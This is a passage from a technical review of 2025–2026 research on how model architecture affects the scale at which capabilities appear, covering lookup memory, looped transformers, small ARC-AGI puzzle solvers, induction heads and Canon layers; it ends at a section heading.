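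### Engram's lookup table

*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes Engram, a design from DeepSeek and Peking University that uses a simpler lookup. At each point in the text, Engram uses a fixed formula to turn the last two or three tokens into addresses in a table of trained values, so a phrase such as "Alexander the Great" always leads to the same entries. The network then weights these entries according to the context, which helps when a phrase is ambiguous or several phrases share an entry.

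The researchers trained four models on the same 262 billion tokens in the same order. PopQA tests factual recall, and BIG-Bench Hard consists of difficult tasks that mostly require reasoning.

| Model | Total parameters | Used per token | TriviaQA | PopQA | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 4.1 billion | 3.8 billion | 33.0 | 15.1 | 42.8 |
| Mixture of experts | 26.7 billion | 3.8 billion | 48.8 | 19.2 | 50.9 |
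| Engram, 5.7 billion in the table | 26.7 billion | 3.8 billion | 50.7 | 19.4 | 55.9 |
| Engram, 18.5 billion in the table | 39.5 billion | 3.8 billion | 51.8 | 21.2 | 57.5 |

The mixture of experts scored almost 16 points higher on TriviaQA than the dense model, with more than six times the total parameters but no more used per token. Replacing some experts with an Engram table of the same size then added only 1.9 points on TriviaQA and 0.2 on PopQA, compared with 5 on BIG-Bench Hard. This is consistent with a storage floor, under which rearranging a fixed number of parameters should do little for factual recall. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the lookup helps reasoning because the early layers no longer have to work out what common names and phrases refer to.

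When the researchers switched off the table in the trained model, the model kept 29% of its TriviaQA score but 81–93% of its reading comprehension scores. Many of the facts therefore seem to depend on the table. The test somewhat exaggerates this dependence, because the rest of the network was trained with the table and was not retrained without it.

Engram also changes which hardware has to hold the parameters. The addresses depend only on the text, so the computer can fetch entries before the network uses them. Cheng and colleagues put a 100-billion-parameter table in a computer's ordinary memory instead of its graphics processor's memory, which slowed text generation by at most 2.8%. The parameters still take up space, but ordinary memory is cheaper and much more plentiful.

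### Retrieval from outside the model

Retrieval lets a model answer questions about many facts without storing them in its parameters. A system searches an outside collection of text and adds a relevant passage to the prompt, and the model takes the answer from that passage. Storing the billion facts outside the model would take at least 3.75 gigabytes, and considerably more if they were kept as ordinary sentences. The model would need no extra parameters as the number of facts grew.

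*NanoKnow* (2026) measures the benefit of such a passage for three sizes of nanochat, a family of small open models. On a set of real search questions, a passage containing the answer multiplied accuracy by 2.4 for the smallest model, 2.1 for the middle one and 1.9 for the largest. The smaller models gained proportionally more because they had memorized fewer answers. The researchers supplied the passage directly, so these figures don't account for searches that find the wrong text. The models also did better on questions whose answers had appeared in their training data, which suggests that an outside store doesn't fully replace knowledge held in the parameters.

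Retrieval thus lets a system answer factual questions with fewer parameters, but it doesn't reduce the number needed to answer them from memory. It also adds a search and more text to process for each question.

### Whether recall stops improving with size

In *Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models*, Marín (2025) reports that increasing model size beyond 1 to 2 billion parameters brought almost no improvement on what he calls knowledge tasks. He tested Meta's OPT models with 125 million to 30 billion parameters and Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion. Accuracy stayed at 19–20% at every size, even though the loss fell by 31%. These results conflict with the view that a model's knowledge depends on its total parameters, since larger models should then keep recalling more facts.

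The experiment is a poor test of factual recall. All 250 questions came from the mathematics parts of MMLU, where many answers require calculation. Every model scored below the 25% expected from guessing, so the flat results can't show where an ability levels off. In Wei and colleagues' survey, GPT-3 needed 175 billion parameters to beat guessing on MMLU, so the OPT and Pythia models may have been too small to do so. Marín's results also vary widely between tests. In a separate experiment, two of the OPT models scored 50% and 44% on MMLU before he altered them. Those scores are multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests a very small sample.

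Marín cautions that he ran the tests in January 2024 and that the training of these two families could be the cause. That seems likely, since the dense 4.1-billion-parameter transformer in Cheng and colleagues' comparison scored 48.6% on the full MMLU.

Newer studies of actual recall contradict the claim of a ceiling. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) finds that recall rose steadily with the logarithm of size across 16 dense models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. In *Beyond Questions* (2026), the correlation between knowledge scores and the logarithm of total parameters was 0.85 for ten open models. There were exceptions, such as Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion parameters but scored below a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tests whether models can recall every documented answer to obscure questions that have several. Open models below 10 billion parameters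 did so 5.5% of the time on average, while the best open model above a trillion did so 52.4% of the time.

Li's study covers the widest range, with 93 open models from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to the score. Li explains that larger models can store rarer facts, and that there are far more rare facts than common ones. Each equal gain in accuracy therefore takes more storage than the last, even if bits per parameter stay constant. The study somewhat overstates the link between size and score, because Li discarded questions that a smaller reference model got right and a larger one got wrong.

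He also checked whether newer models know more than older ones of the same size. Across 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, scores at a given size rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The scores may understate progress, because refusals count as wrong answers and some newer models refuse more often. But if knowledge per parameter had doubled every three and a half months, as one published trend for general capability would imply, scores would have risen about ten times as fast.

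## 2025–2026: reusing layers instead of adding them

Storing facts takes parameters in every design tested so far. Reasoning may depend more on depth, the number of layers the text passes through, and those layers don't all have to be different. A looped model applies the same layers several times, so it has the depth of a large model with the parameters of a small one. If reasoning mainly requires depth, looping should lower the number of parameters at which reasoning appears.

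### How a looped model works

*Universal Transformers* (2018) brought this idea to the transformer. An ordinary 12-layer transformer passes the text once through each of 12 sets of parameters, while a Universal Transformer passes it repeatedly through one set. As *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) describes it, each step first uses attention to update each token's internal representation with information from the others, then passes it through a small feed-forward network. The new representations go back into the same layer, with an added signal marking the number of the current step.

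Newer designs often loop only the middle of the network. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) presents a model with two layers that process the incoming text, a block of four layers that repeats, and two layers that produce the prediction. The block starts from random numbers and receives the processed text again at every repetition. The number of repetitions varies during training and averages 32. With 32 repetitions, the text passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers, although the model has only eight distinct layers.

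The number of loops can be fixed, or the model can learn when to stop. Learned stopping saves computation on easy inputs but can fail on hard ones. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) reports testing a Universal Transformer with learned stopping on whether two points in a network were connected. When the route between them had eight or more links, the model did no better than guessing. It ran barely more loops for longer routes.

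### Counting parameters and compute

Suppose a model has six layers and applies them four times. A standard transformer layer has about 12 × width² parameters, which is 50 million at a width of 2,048. Leaving out the parameters that convert tokens to numbers and back, the count is:

| Model | Parameters | Operations per token when answering | Training compute for 250 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
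| 6 layers, applied once | 0.3 billion | 0.6 billion | 4.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP |
| 6 layers, applied 4 times | 0.3 billion | 2.4 billion | 1.8 × 10²¹ FLOP |
| 24 layers, applied once | 1.2 billion | 2.4 billion | 1.8 × 10²¹ FLOP |

The usual rule for training compute, 6 × parameters × tokens, therefore needs an extra factor for the number of loops. If the looped model gains an ability that otherwise requires 24 separate layers, the parameter threshold falls fourfold, which lets the model fit on a smaller device, but the training compute threshold stays the same.

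### Reasoning with a quarter of the parameters

Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025) tested this case in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*. They began with artificial tasks that the models had to answer without writing out steps. On sums of 32 three-digit numbers, a one-layer transformer got nothing right. The same layer applied 12 times got 99.6% right, and a model with 12 separate layers got 100%. On chains of arithmetic definitions, one layer applied once got 24.5% right, while one layer applied eight times got 73.2%, matching eight separate layers.

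The researchers then trained language models of up to about 1 billion parameters on 250 billion tokens of the same text. The "reasoning primitives" in the last column are short puzzles such as finding *d* when *a* = 1, *b* = 2, *c* = *a* and *d* = *b*.

| Model | Loss | Facts from memory | Questions about a given passage | Math word problems | Reasoning primitives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 layers | 2.22 | 4.0 | 19.3 | 17.7 | 24.1 |
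| 6 layers, applied 4 times | 2.13 | 8.2 | 28.7 | 29.8 | 56.1 |
| 24 layers | 2.00 | 11.2 | 33.9 | 29.3 | 47.5 |

With a quarter of the layers, the looped model matched the large one on word problems and beat it on the primitives, even though its loss was clearly worse. It did worse on facts and on questions about a passage. The primitives result is fairly reliable, since all five looped designs scored between 51 and 57. The word-problem scores varied more, with 34.3 for 12 layers applied twice, 28.4 for eight layers applied three times and 24.8 for four layers applied six times, so a difference of a few points means little.

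The plain six-layer model used only a quarter of the training compute, which makes the comparison with it less informative. Training it on four times as much text might close some of the gap.

### Better reasoning at the same loss

Comparisons of Llama and Mamba had suggested that architecture mainly changes how much compute a model needs to reach a given loss, and that models with equal loss have similar abilities. Looping is an exception. Saunshi and colleagues measured loss and test scores every 20,000 steps in the later part of training. At equal loss, looped and plain models with the same number of layers scored about the same on recalling facts from memory, but the looped models scored higher on word problems and on questions about a passage, and much higher on the primitives.

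A looped model also does more computation per token than the plain model it is compared with, so depth could explain part of the difference. It can't explain all of it, because the 24-layer model was just as deep and had a lower loss but still did worse on the primitives.

Another experiment suggests that repetition itself helps. The researchers trained a model with 24 separate layers and added a penalty that pushed each block of four layers to resemble the next. The penalty barely changed the model's loss (2.00), but it raised the score from 29.3 to 36.4 on word problems and from 47.5 to 57.2 on the primitives. The model's size stayed the same and its compute nearly so, so part of the benefit of looping may be available through a change in training, without a looped architecture. However, a weaker penalty lowered the score on the primitives from 47.5 to 42.5.

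### Looped models with billions of parameters

Geiping and colleagues trained a 3.5-billion-parameter looped model on about 800 billion tokens. They estimate that this took nearly as much compute as training an ordinary 32-billion-parameter transformer on the same amount of text. Two earlier attempts had failed. In one, the representations of all tokens became almost identical, and in the other, the model learned not to use the previous loop's result, so extra loops did nothing.

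To measure the effect of looping, the researchers trained the same network with a single pass through the block. After 180 billion tokens, the looped version solved 9–10% of the word problems in GSM8K and the single-pass version about 2%. On SciQ, a set of science questions that mostly test recall, the scores were proportionally closer, at 80.6% and 73.2%. The data and parameters were the same, but by the 32-billion estimate the looped version used about nine times as much compute per token. The experiment shows that extra computation can substitute for parameters, but not that looping is the best way to use it.

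The finished model solved 35–42% of GSM8K, depending on how strictly the answers were scored. OLMo 2, an ordinary 7-billion-parameter transformer trained on 4 trillion tokens, solved 62–66%. By the usual rule for estimating training compute, the finished model took about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP and OLMo 2 about 1.7 × 10²³. OLMo 2 had more carefully selected data, and Geiping's team never lowered the learning rate at the end of training, a step that usually improves a model. Even so, the looped model showed no visible advantage in compute, though it had half the parameters.

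The strongest claims for looping come from Ouro, a pair of models with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters that Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*. Both apply all their layers four times and trained on 7.7 trillion tokens. Here the smaller one is set against two ordinary transformers, with training compute estimated from the published sizes, tokens and loops:

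| Model | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard | GSM8K | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro | 1.4 billion | 3.6 × 10²³ | 67.4 | 71.0 | 78.9 | 82.4 |
| Qwen3 | 4 billion | 8.6 × 10²³ | 73.2 | 71.0 | 72.9 | 59.6 |
| Gemma 3 | 4 billion | 1.0 × 10²³ | 58.4 | 66.3 | 68.7 | 68.6 |

Ouro matched or beat Qwen3 on reasoning and mathematics with about a third of the parameters and less than half the compute. This can't all be credited to looping, because each model had different training data. Gemma 3 beat Qwen3 on MATH500 with a ninth of the compute, even though both are ordinary transformers of the same size. Ouro's later training included a lot of mathematics and code, and questions with worked solutions. Zhu and colleagues did not train an ordinary transformer of comparable size on the same data, which would have been the most useful comparison.

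After training, the smaller Ouro model scored 41% on MMLU when run with one loop, 60% with two, and 67% with three or four. With eight loops, more than it had trained with, it fell to 64%. The model clearly depends on its loops, but these scores don't show how well the same network would have done if it had trained with only one.

Looping can also use more working memory, because each loop produces its own record of the earlier tokens for attention. Keeping only the last loop's record while generating text cut this memory to a quarter and lowered the GSM8K score only from 78.92 to 78.85.

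### How much one more loop is worth

Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026) measured the trade-off directly in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* They trained 116 models on the same educational web text with compute budgets from about 5 × 10¹⁷ to 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. In every model the text passed through 20 layers, but the middle part consisted of 16 separate layers, eight applied twice, four applied four times or two applied eight times. They fitted the losses with an extended version of Hoffmann and colleagues' law:

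L = E + A/(N_once + r^φ N_rec)^α + B/D^β

N_once is the number of parameters that the model uses once per token, N_rec is the number in the repeated block, and *r* is the number of loops. The exponent φ measures how much repetition helps. If φ were 1, a block applied four times would lower the loss as much as four separate blocks, and if φ were 0, repeating it would not lower the loss at all. The fit gave φ = 0.46, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.41 to 0.53. A block applied four times therefore lowers the loss as much as 4^0.46, or about 1.9, separate blocks, although it takes the computation of four.

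For example, a 410-million-parameter model with four loops reached the loss of an ordinary 580-million-parameter model, but training it took as much compute as training a 1-billion-parameter one. It had 29% fewer parameters than the model it matched and used about 1.7 times the compute. At equal compute, the four-loop models' loss was 0.05 to 0.08 higher than that of ordinary transformers, and the gap was still 0.06 in a run with about 20 times the largest budget. Looping therefore reduces the number of parameters needed to reach a given loss but increases the compute needed. Schwethelm and colleagues treat their formula as an approximation for the range they tested, since taken literally it implies that enough loops could reduce the parameters needed to almost none.

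The value of φ depends on the design. It rose to 0.65 when the researchers added hyperconnections, which carry information between loops along several parallel paths. It fell to 0.38 with a common shortcut that computes training corrections only for the later loops. Both changes lowered the looped models' loss, but the shortcut did so by freeing compute for training on more text.

These experiments did not settle whether looping improves reasoning. Looped and ordinary models showed no consistent difference in their scores on word problems and reasoning primitives. Looped models may perform as well on these tasks with fewer parameters, or the models tested may have been too small for an effect to appear. Saunshi's billion-parameter models used several times more compute than the largest run here.

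Larger-scale evidence favors looping for reasoning. Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts*, report that a looped mixture-of-experts model matched an unlooped one about twice its size on reasoning tests, with equal training compute and over a trillion tokens of text. Looping again roughly halved the parameters needed but did not reduce the compute. *Parcae* (2026) also found predictable scaling laws for looped models, but cautions that its results come from small models and may not hold at large compute budgets.

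### Storing facts and combining them

Looping does not appear to increase the number of facts a model can store. Zhu and colleagues repeated Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment with invented biographies, using models of 1 to 40 million parameters. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter with either one loop or four. If a model already stores as many facts as it can, looping it four times per token would therefore roughly quadruple its training compute without letting it store more.

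Looping can still improve scores on factual questions. In Saunshi's experiment, looping six layers raised the score from 4.0 to 8.2. A model that hasn't reached its storage capacity may learn or retrieve facts better with more computation. Geiping's team suggest that their model reasons well but has memorized little, because its score on a science test rose by 11 points when the prompt supplied a relevant fact. This is weak evidence, since Pythia, an ordinary 12-billion-parameter transformer, gained 12.6 points from the same help.

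The benefit is clearer when a model has to combine what it knows. Zhu and colleagues trained small models to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions modulo 23 without writing out any steps. On the longest expressions, with 24 operations, three layers applied once scored 11.0%, three layers applied four times scored 92.2%, and 12 separate layers scored 34.8%. The model that reused its layers did the same amount of computation as the 12-layer model, so in this case the ability appeared with less training compute as well as fewer parameters. However, the 12-layer model had scored 94.4% on expressions with up to 16 operations. A drop that steep could be due to an unlucky training run, since Zhao and colleagues found that chance can decide whether a small model learns such a task.

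Looped models also needed fewer examples to learn to answer questions that chain three memorized facts. Zhu and colleagues think this is because an ordinary transformer may have to learn separately in several layers how to look up a fact, whereas a looped model learns the procedure once and reuses it.

### Very small puzzle solvers

In 2025, much smaller looped networks attracted attention for their scores on ARC-AGI, a benchmark that François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each task shows a few pairs of colored grids, with the same unstated rule turning the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver must infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rules differ from task to task, so the test is meant to measure how well a system learns something new from a few examples. A harder version, ARC-AGI-2, followed in 2025.

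*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025) presents HRM, a network with 27 million parameters that learned from about 1,000 examples without pretraining on text. One part of the network updates slowly and is meant to plan, while another updates quickly and works out details. An outer loop feeds the result back to be refined. HRM scored about 40% on the public tasks of ARC-AGI-1, and its developers also report strong results on sudoku and mazes.

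*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) introduced the simpler Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which replaces HRM's two networks with a single two-layer network of 7 million parameters. TRM keeps a draft answer and a set of numerical working notes. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the network updates the notes several times using the question and the draft, then updates the draft using the notes, and runs this cycle up to 16 times. TRM scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, higher than several large language models of the time, including DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

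### Where HRM's score came from

The organization behind the benchmark tested HRM on hidden tasks and then changed its parts one at a time. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* gives its scores on the hidden tasks as 32% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on ARC-AGI-2. The experiments with altered versions used the public tasks, where the original scored 41%:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
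| An ordinary transformer of the same size in place of the slow and fast parts | Within about 5 points of HRM |
| Two passes through the outer loop instead of one | 13 points higher |
| Eight passes instead of one | Score doubled |
| Training only on the 400 tasks used for the test | 31% instead of 41% |
| 30 altered copies of each task instead of 1,000 | Within 4% of the best result |

HRM's division into slow and fast parts, which gave the model its name, contributed little. HRM used more compute than the transformer that replaced it, which may account for some of its remaining lead. Repeated refinement mattered much more, mostly during training. A model trained with 16 passes but allowed only one when answering scored over 15 points higher than one trained with a single pass.

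The training data explain much of the rest. HRM trained on the example pairs of the tasks it was tested on, in many rotated, flipped and recolored versions. The answers to the test grids stayed hidden, so this wasn't cheating, but it means most of the learning was specific to those tasks. When HRM solves a puzzle, it receives only the new grid and an identification number, not the example pairs. It must have learned during training which rule belongs to that number, and therefore can't attempt a task whose number wasn't in its training data.

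This is why the scores don't show that general reasoning can appear at a few million parameters. A language model has to infer the rule from new examples in its prompt, using the same parameters it uses for law, cooking and Python. HRM learns its rules beforehand, in training, and can do nothing else. Specialization can reduce the required size even further, since a short conventional program can solve any sudoku with no trained parameters. CompressARC, which ARC Prize also honored in 2025, trains on one puzzle at a time with no other data and still solves 20–34% of ARC-AGI-1.

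HRM and TRM show that a few million parameters are enough to represent many ARC-AGI rules once the network has learned them. The minimum size needed to match TRM's accuracy on that task is therefore at most 7 million parameters. A general model would also need to understand the prompt, recognize the kind of problem and choose a method, and neither network was trained to do any of these.

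## 2022–2026: how capabilities form and which designs speed them up

HRM had to learn the rule of every puzzle during training. Language models can also pick up a new pattern from the prompt alone, an ability called in-context learning. Researchers have traced part of this ability to specific operations inside transformers and changed those operations so that the ability forms earlier in training or in models with fewer layers.

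### Induction heads

Suppose a text mentions "Marta Quill", and "Marta" appears again many words later. A model that has never seen this name can still predict "Quill" by finding the earlier "Marta" and repeating the token that followed it. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied how pairs of attention heads, the attention operations that each layer runs in parallel, copy tokens this way.

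A head in an earlier layer copies information about each token into the token after it, so the representation of "Quill" records that "Marta" came just before. At the second "Marta", a head in a later layer, called the induction head, searches for tokens that followed a "Marta", finds "Quill", and raises the probability that "Quill" comes next. The method works for any two tokens, including ones that never occurred together in training. It normally takes two layers because the copying has to happen before the search.

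Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training and measured how much better they predicted the 500th token of a passage than the 50th. At first, the difference in loss was less than 0.15. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, it jumped to about 0.4 and stayed there, which means the models typically gave the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th (e^0.4 ≈ 1.5). Induction heads formed in the same period. On the opening of a Harry Potter novel, the models got better at completing the name "Dursleys" when it recurred. They got worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

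The final difference was about the same in models of many sizes, so the number of parameters mattered little once a model had two layers. One-layer models never formed induction heads and gained little from the extra context.

### One extra number per head

In attention, as in a memory layer, the keys that best match a query get the most weight, but here each key comes from a token in the text. In a one-layer model, the key for "Quill" describes only "Quill", so a search for what followed "Marta" cannot find it. Olsson and colleagues therefore mixed each key with the one before it:

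new key_j = s × key_j + (1 − s) × key_(j−1)

Here *j* is the token's position, and each head learns its own value of *s* between 0 and 1. The key for "Quill" now also includes information about "Marta". This change adds one number per head and let one-layer models develop in-context learning, which had previously required at least two layers. Deeper models developed it earlier in training.

This experiment is good evidence that architecture can set a threshold, because the researchers changed a single operation and got the result they expected from the mechanism. In small models made only of attention layers, removing the induction heads after training also removed almost all in-context learning. The evidence for large models is weaker, because the researchers did not remove heads from their largest models and had only about 15 snapshots of each one's training. Something else, such as learning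 to combine the work of several layers, could have produced both the induction heads and the better predictions.

### Few-shot learning and the data it needs

Repeating a name is simpler than learning a new category from a few examples. *The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning* (2023) notes that induction heads often form before in-context learning abruptly improves, and suggests they may help more complex abilities form.

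Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) investigated when a network acquires few-shot learning without explicit training in it, in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*. Each training sequence showed eight handwritten characters with their labels, then another character for the network to label. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could memorize it. The test sequences showed two unfamiliar characters, four times each, with the labels 0 and 1 assigned at random, so the network could work out the right answer only from the examples in the sequence.

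A 12-layer transformer learned to use examples in its input only when the same character appeared several times within a sequence and the data contained many different characters, each of them rare. Ordinary language has both properties. Increasing the number of characters from 100 to 1,600 improved few-shot learning but weakened memorization. The transformer did well at both when a few characters were very common and most were rare, roughly as words are in natural language. A researcher who had tried only data without these properties might have concluded that few-shot learning needed a larger model.

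The architecture mattered too. On data that worked for the transformer, an LSTM and a simpler recurrent network never beat guessing, even though they had as many layers and parameters and the researchers tried many training settings. Other neural networks can learn from examples, however. Chan and colleagues cite work from 2016, before the transformer existed, in which networks did so after training designed for that purpose. Their own experiment shows only that two recurrent designs, both from before 2000, failed to pick up the ability from training data that didn't require it.

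### Why larger models acquire a skill sooner

If a skill depends on attention heads that find the right tokens, larger models may acquire it sooner because they learn sooner which tokens to attend to. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026), using Pythia transformers with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. They used ten training runs per size, each with a different random initialization.

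In one test, the prompt listed the numbers 1 to 9, then 1 to 8, and the model had to continue with 9. All ten models with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million learned this, but some smaller models never did. Larger models also learned it earlier on average. Within a training run, the probability of the right answer stayed very low and then jumped from one checkpoint to the next, so all-or-nothing scoring can't explain the jump. Chance played a role, as Zhao and colleagues had found by comparing finished models.

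Baherwani and colleagues then compared the checkpoints just before and just after the jump. Some heads that had spread their attention almost evenly over the prompt now focused on the previous token or on the token to copy. Putting the attention weights of up to 16 heads from the later checkpoint into the earlier one, and changing nothing else, recovered most of the later model's performance. The method also worked for completing a repeated word, continuing a numbered list, and working out which of two people in a sentence receives something. The earlier model could apparently already use the information once its heads attended to the right tokens.

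The experiment probably makes the effect look somewhat cleaner than it is, because the transferred weights came from the same prompt used for the test, and the researchers chose the heads that helped most on that prompt. In the 410-million-parameter models, the sets of most helpful heads for different copying prompts overlapped by 23% on average, compared with about 5% expected by chance. The models therefore reused many heads across prompts, but also used others that differed between prompts.

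### Supplying the right pattern

Ordinary text has no single correct attention pattern, so Baherwani and colleagues invented two tasks that each have one. In the parity task, the model reads 16 random bits and must produce 16 new ones. Each new bit is the parity of a few of the original bits (three in the basic version). The positions of those original bits stay the same throughout training, and the model has to discover them.

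In the automaton task, the model reads rows of colored cells. Each cell's color depends on three neighboring cells in the previous row, according to one of up to 256 rules. The model must infer the rule from the earlier rows.

The parity task is hard when there are many possible patterns. There are 560 ways to choose 3 positions out of 16, 12,870 ways to choose 8, and one way to choose all 16. A transformer learned the 3-position and 16-position versions but made almost no progress on the 8-position version in 10,000 training steps. Longer inputs had a similar effect on the automaton task, where the transformer made no progress in 10,000 steps once each row had 512 cells.

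The delay disappeared when the researchers raised the attention scores of the correct positions. The model then learned the 8-position parity task in under 1,000 steps, and began to improve on the automaton task after about 100 steps, however long the rows were. The method requires knowing the correct pattern in advance, so it does not directly apply to ordinary text. But its success shows that the models that failed had enough parameters for these tasks.

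### Designs that help one task and hurt another

Baherwani and colleagues also varied the architecture:

| Change | Parity task | Automaton task |
|---|---|---|
| More heads of the same size | Better | Better |
| Same width split into 128 heads of one number each | Learned quickly | Much slower than with fewer, larger heads |
| More layers | No benefit, or much worse | Better when there were many rules |
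| MLP-Mixer instead of a transformer | About ten times faster | Worse |
| Mamba, Gated DeltaNet or RWKV instead of a transformer | Worse | Worse |

The researchers think more heads help because each one is a separate chance to learn a useful pattern. Larger models usually have more heads, so a smaller model might gain some of the advantage of size by dividing its width among more of them. In the automaton task, however, each head also needs enough capacity to carry information about the rule, which limits how far the width can be divided.

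MLP-Mixer replaces attention with a trained table of weights that combines fixed positions in the input. This suits the parity task, where the relevant positions never change. On the automaton task, it probably has to learn the same three-cell pattern separately for every position, whereas attention can learn it once. Depth involved a similar trade-off. A one-layer transformer solved the parity task, but models with 8 or 12 layers did not solve it within 10,000 steps.

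One design can therefore lower the threshold for one skill and raise it for another. A gain on a single task is also a poor predictor of language performance, because the relevant words can appear almost anywhere in a text. For example, Tay and colleagues found that MLP-Mixer did poorly on SuperGLUE for its size.

Data can speed up the same process. Baherwani and colleagues trained 160-million-parameter transformers briefly on artificial sequences before ordinary text. The models tended to start completing repeated words earlier, even counting the extra training, but they did not consistently learn numbered lists earlier. The evidence is thin because each condition had four runs.

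All of these skills are elementary, and the language models had fewer than a billion parameters. The results fit the quantization model, a hypothesis that the smooth fall in loss is the combined effect of many small skills, each learned abruptly. Baherwani and colleagues say it is an open question whether the same mechanism explains more sophisticated abilities. Their artificial tasks used fixed positions, whereas an induction head has to find the right position from the content of the text.

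### Canon layers

A change similar to the mixed keys can help throughout the network. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models: Part 4.1*, introduced Canon layers, which add information from the current token and the three before it to each token's representation:

h′_t = h_t + w₀h_t + w₁h_(t−1) + w₂h_(t−2) + w₃h_(t−3)

Here h_t is the list of numbers that represents token *t*, and each number in the list has its own trained weights. A transformer layer can have Canon layers at up to four points, before and inside its attention and feed-forward parts. Together they increase the parameter count by about 0.5% or less.

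A one-layer transformer needed a width of at least 128 to copy 500 tokens. A width of 16 was enough with either Canon layers or a second ordinary layer. A layer's parameter count grows roughly with the square of its width, so each layer was about 64 times smaller.

Allen-Zhu then measured separate skills in transformers of up to about 100 million parameters, mostly with artificial tasks that allowed no written steps:

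| Skill | Test | Gain from Canon layers |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning depth | Following a chain of links | 2 to 4 times as many links |
| Reasoning breadth | Listing everything an item depends on | Networks about 30% larger |
| Storing knowledge | Recalling invented biographies after 100 exposures | 10–15% more bits per parameter |
| Using stored knowledge | Evaluating arithmetic expressions modulo 23 | Expressions about 30% longer |
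| Language structure | Producing sentences of an artificial grammar | Grammars roughly twice as hard, by Allen-Zhu's estimate |

Canon layers let models follow chains two to four times as long, which is more than saving one layer of attention can explain. The models learned to follow one link, then two, then more, and in some cases Canon layers sped up only the later stages. Allen-Zhu argues that learning longer chains requires training corrections to reach earlier tokens as well as lower layers, and that Canon layers give those corrections a direct route. Allen-Zhu also says that an ordinary transformer could reach comparable accuracy with unlimited training. Canon layers therefore lower the observed threshold for a given training budget, but this is little evidence about whether they lower the minimum scale at which the capability can appear.

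The same tests revealed trade-offs in other design choices. Many recent transformers use gated feed-forward layers, which multiply two transformed versions of their input. Models with these layers were slightly better at using stored knowledge than models with standard ones, but they learned facts more slowly, which helps explain why LLaMA and Mistral stored less than GPT-2 after 100 exposures to each fact. Canon layers recovered about half of that loss. When every model had Canon layers, recurrent designs stored about 40% more knowledge than transformers, but transformers followed chains two to four times as long.

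### The same comparison with billions of parameters

At 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens of ordinary text, random variation between runs hid most of the benefit of Canon layers. For *Physics of Language Models: Part 4.2* (2026), Allen-Zhu therefore ran larger experiments, training 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on 1 or 2 trillion tokens each. At 8 billion parameters, the transformer with Canon layers reached the plain transformer's final MMLU score with about 28% fewer tokens. With the same trillion tokens, the reduction was 25% at 1.3 billion parameters and 32% at 3 billion, so the benefit showed no sign of shrinking as models grew. Canon layers made each training step 2–13% slower, depending on the implementation, but total training time to reach the same score still fell by roughly 20% or more.

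The models with Canon layers also used a reduced form of position encoding, so these figures measure the combined effect of the changes. Each version had only two runs per setting, at different learning rates, and the tests come from the method's inventor.

The study also gives reason to be cautious about crediting elaborate designs. Without the added Canon layers, Gated DeltaNet beat gated linear attention, a simpler recurrent design, by up to 1.1 points on an average of 13 standard tests, but with them the two were within 0.3 points at every size. Much of Gated DeltaNet's advantage on these tests may therefore have come from mixing neighboring tokens, which the much simpler Canon layers can also do.

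Allen-Zhu also tested recall with five sentences that gave people's birth years, mixed with unrelated text. The model then had to give one person's year, and guessing among the five would score 20%. The table compares 8-billion-parameter models, using the best recurrent model in each column:

| Model | Average of 13 standard tests | MMLU | Recall with 500 unrelated tokens | With 2,000 | With 4,000 |
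|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer with Canon layers | 67.7 | 62.4 | At least 99.5% | Over 97% | 94.6% |
| Best recurrent model | 68.2 | 64.0 | 98.2% | 68.2% | 50.2% |

Without the unrelated text, every model scored at least 99%, so modern recurrent networks can use new facts from a prompt, although recalling a stated fact is easier than learning a category from examples. As in Jelassi and colleagues' phone-book test, lack of memory did not cause the failures. Developers who chose a design by its average score would pick the recurrent one, even though it recalls facts from a long prompt much less reliably.

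Neither design could reliably answer a question that took two steps. The prompt gave three people's birth years, said which of them shared a birth year with each of three other people, and asked for the birth year of someone in the second group. Guessing would score 33%. Only the 8-billion-parameter transformers did clearly better, at about 50%, and adding 500 unrelated tokens to the prompt removed most of that advantage.

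In Allen-Zhu's earlier experiments, models of up to about 100 million parameters had followed longer chains than this, even without Canon layers, because their training data consisted of such problems. Like HRM, these models were too specialized to show the minimum size for a general model. But the contrast suggests that the lack of suitable examples in ordinary web text raises that minimum far more than the lack of Canon layers does. Allen-Zhu recommends including simple two-step questions early in pretraining, well before training reaches one trillion tokens.

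## How far thresholds had fallen by 2026 and why

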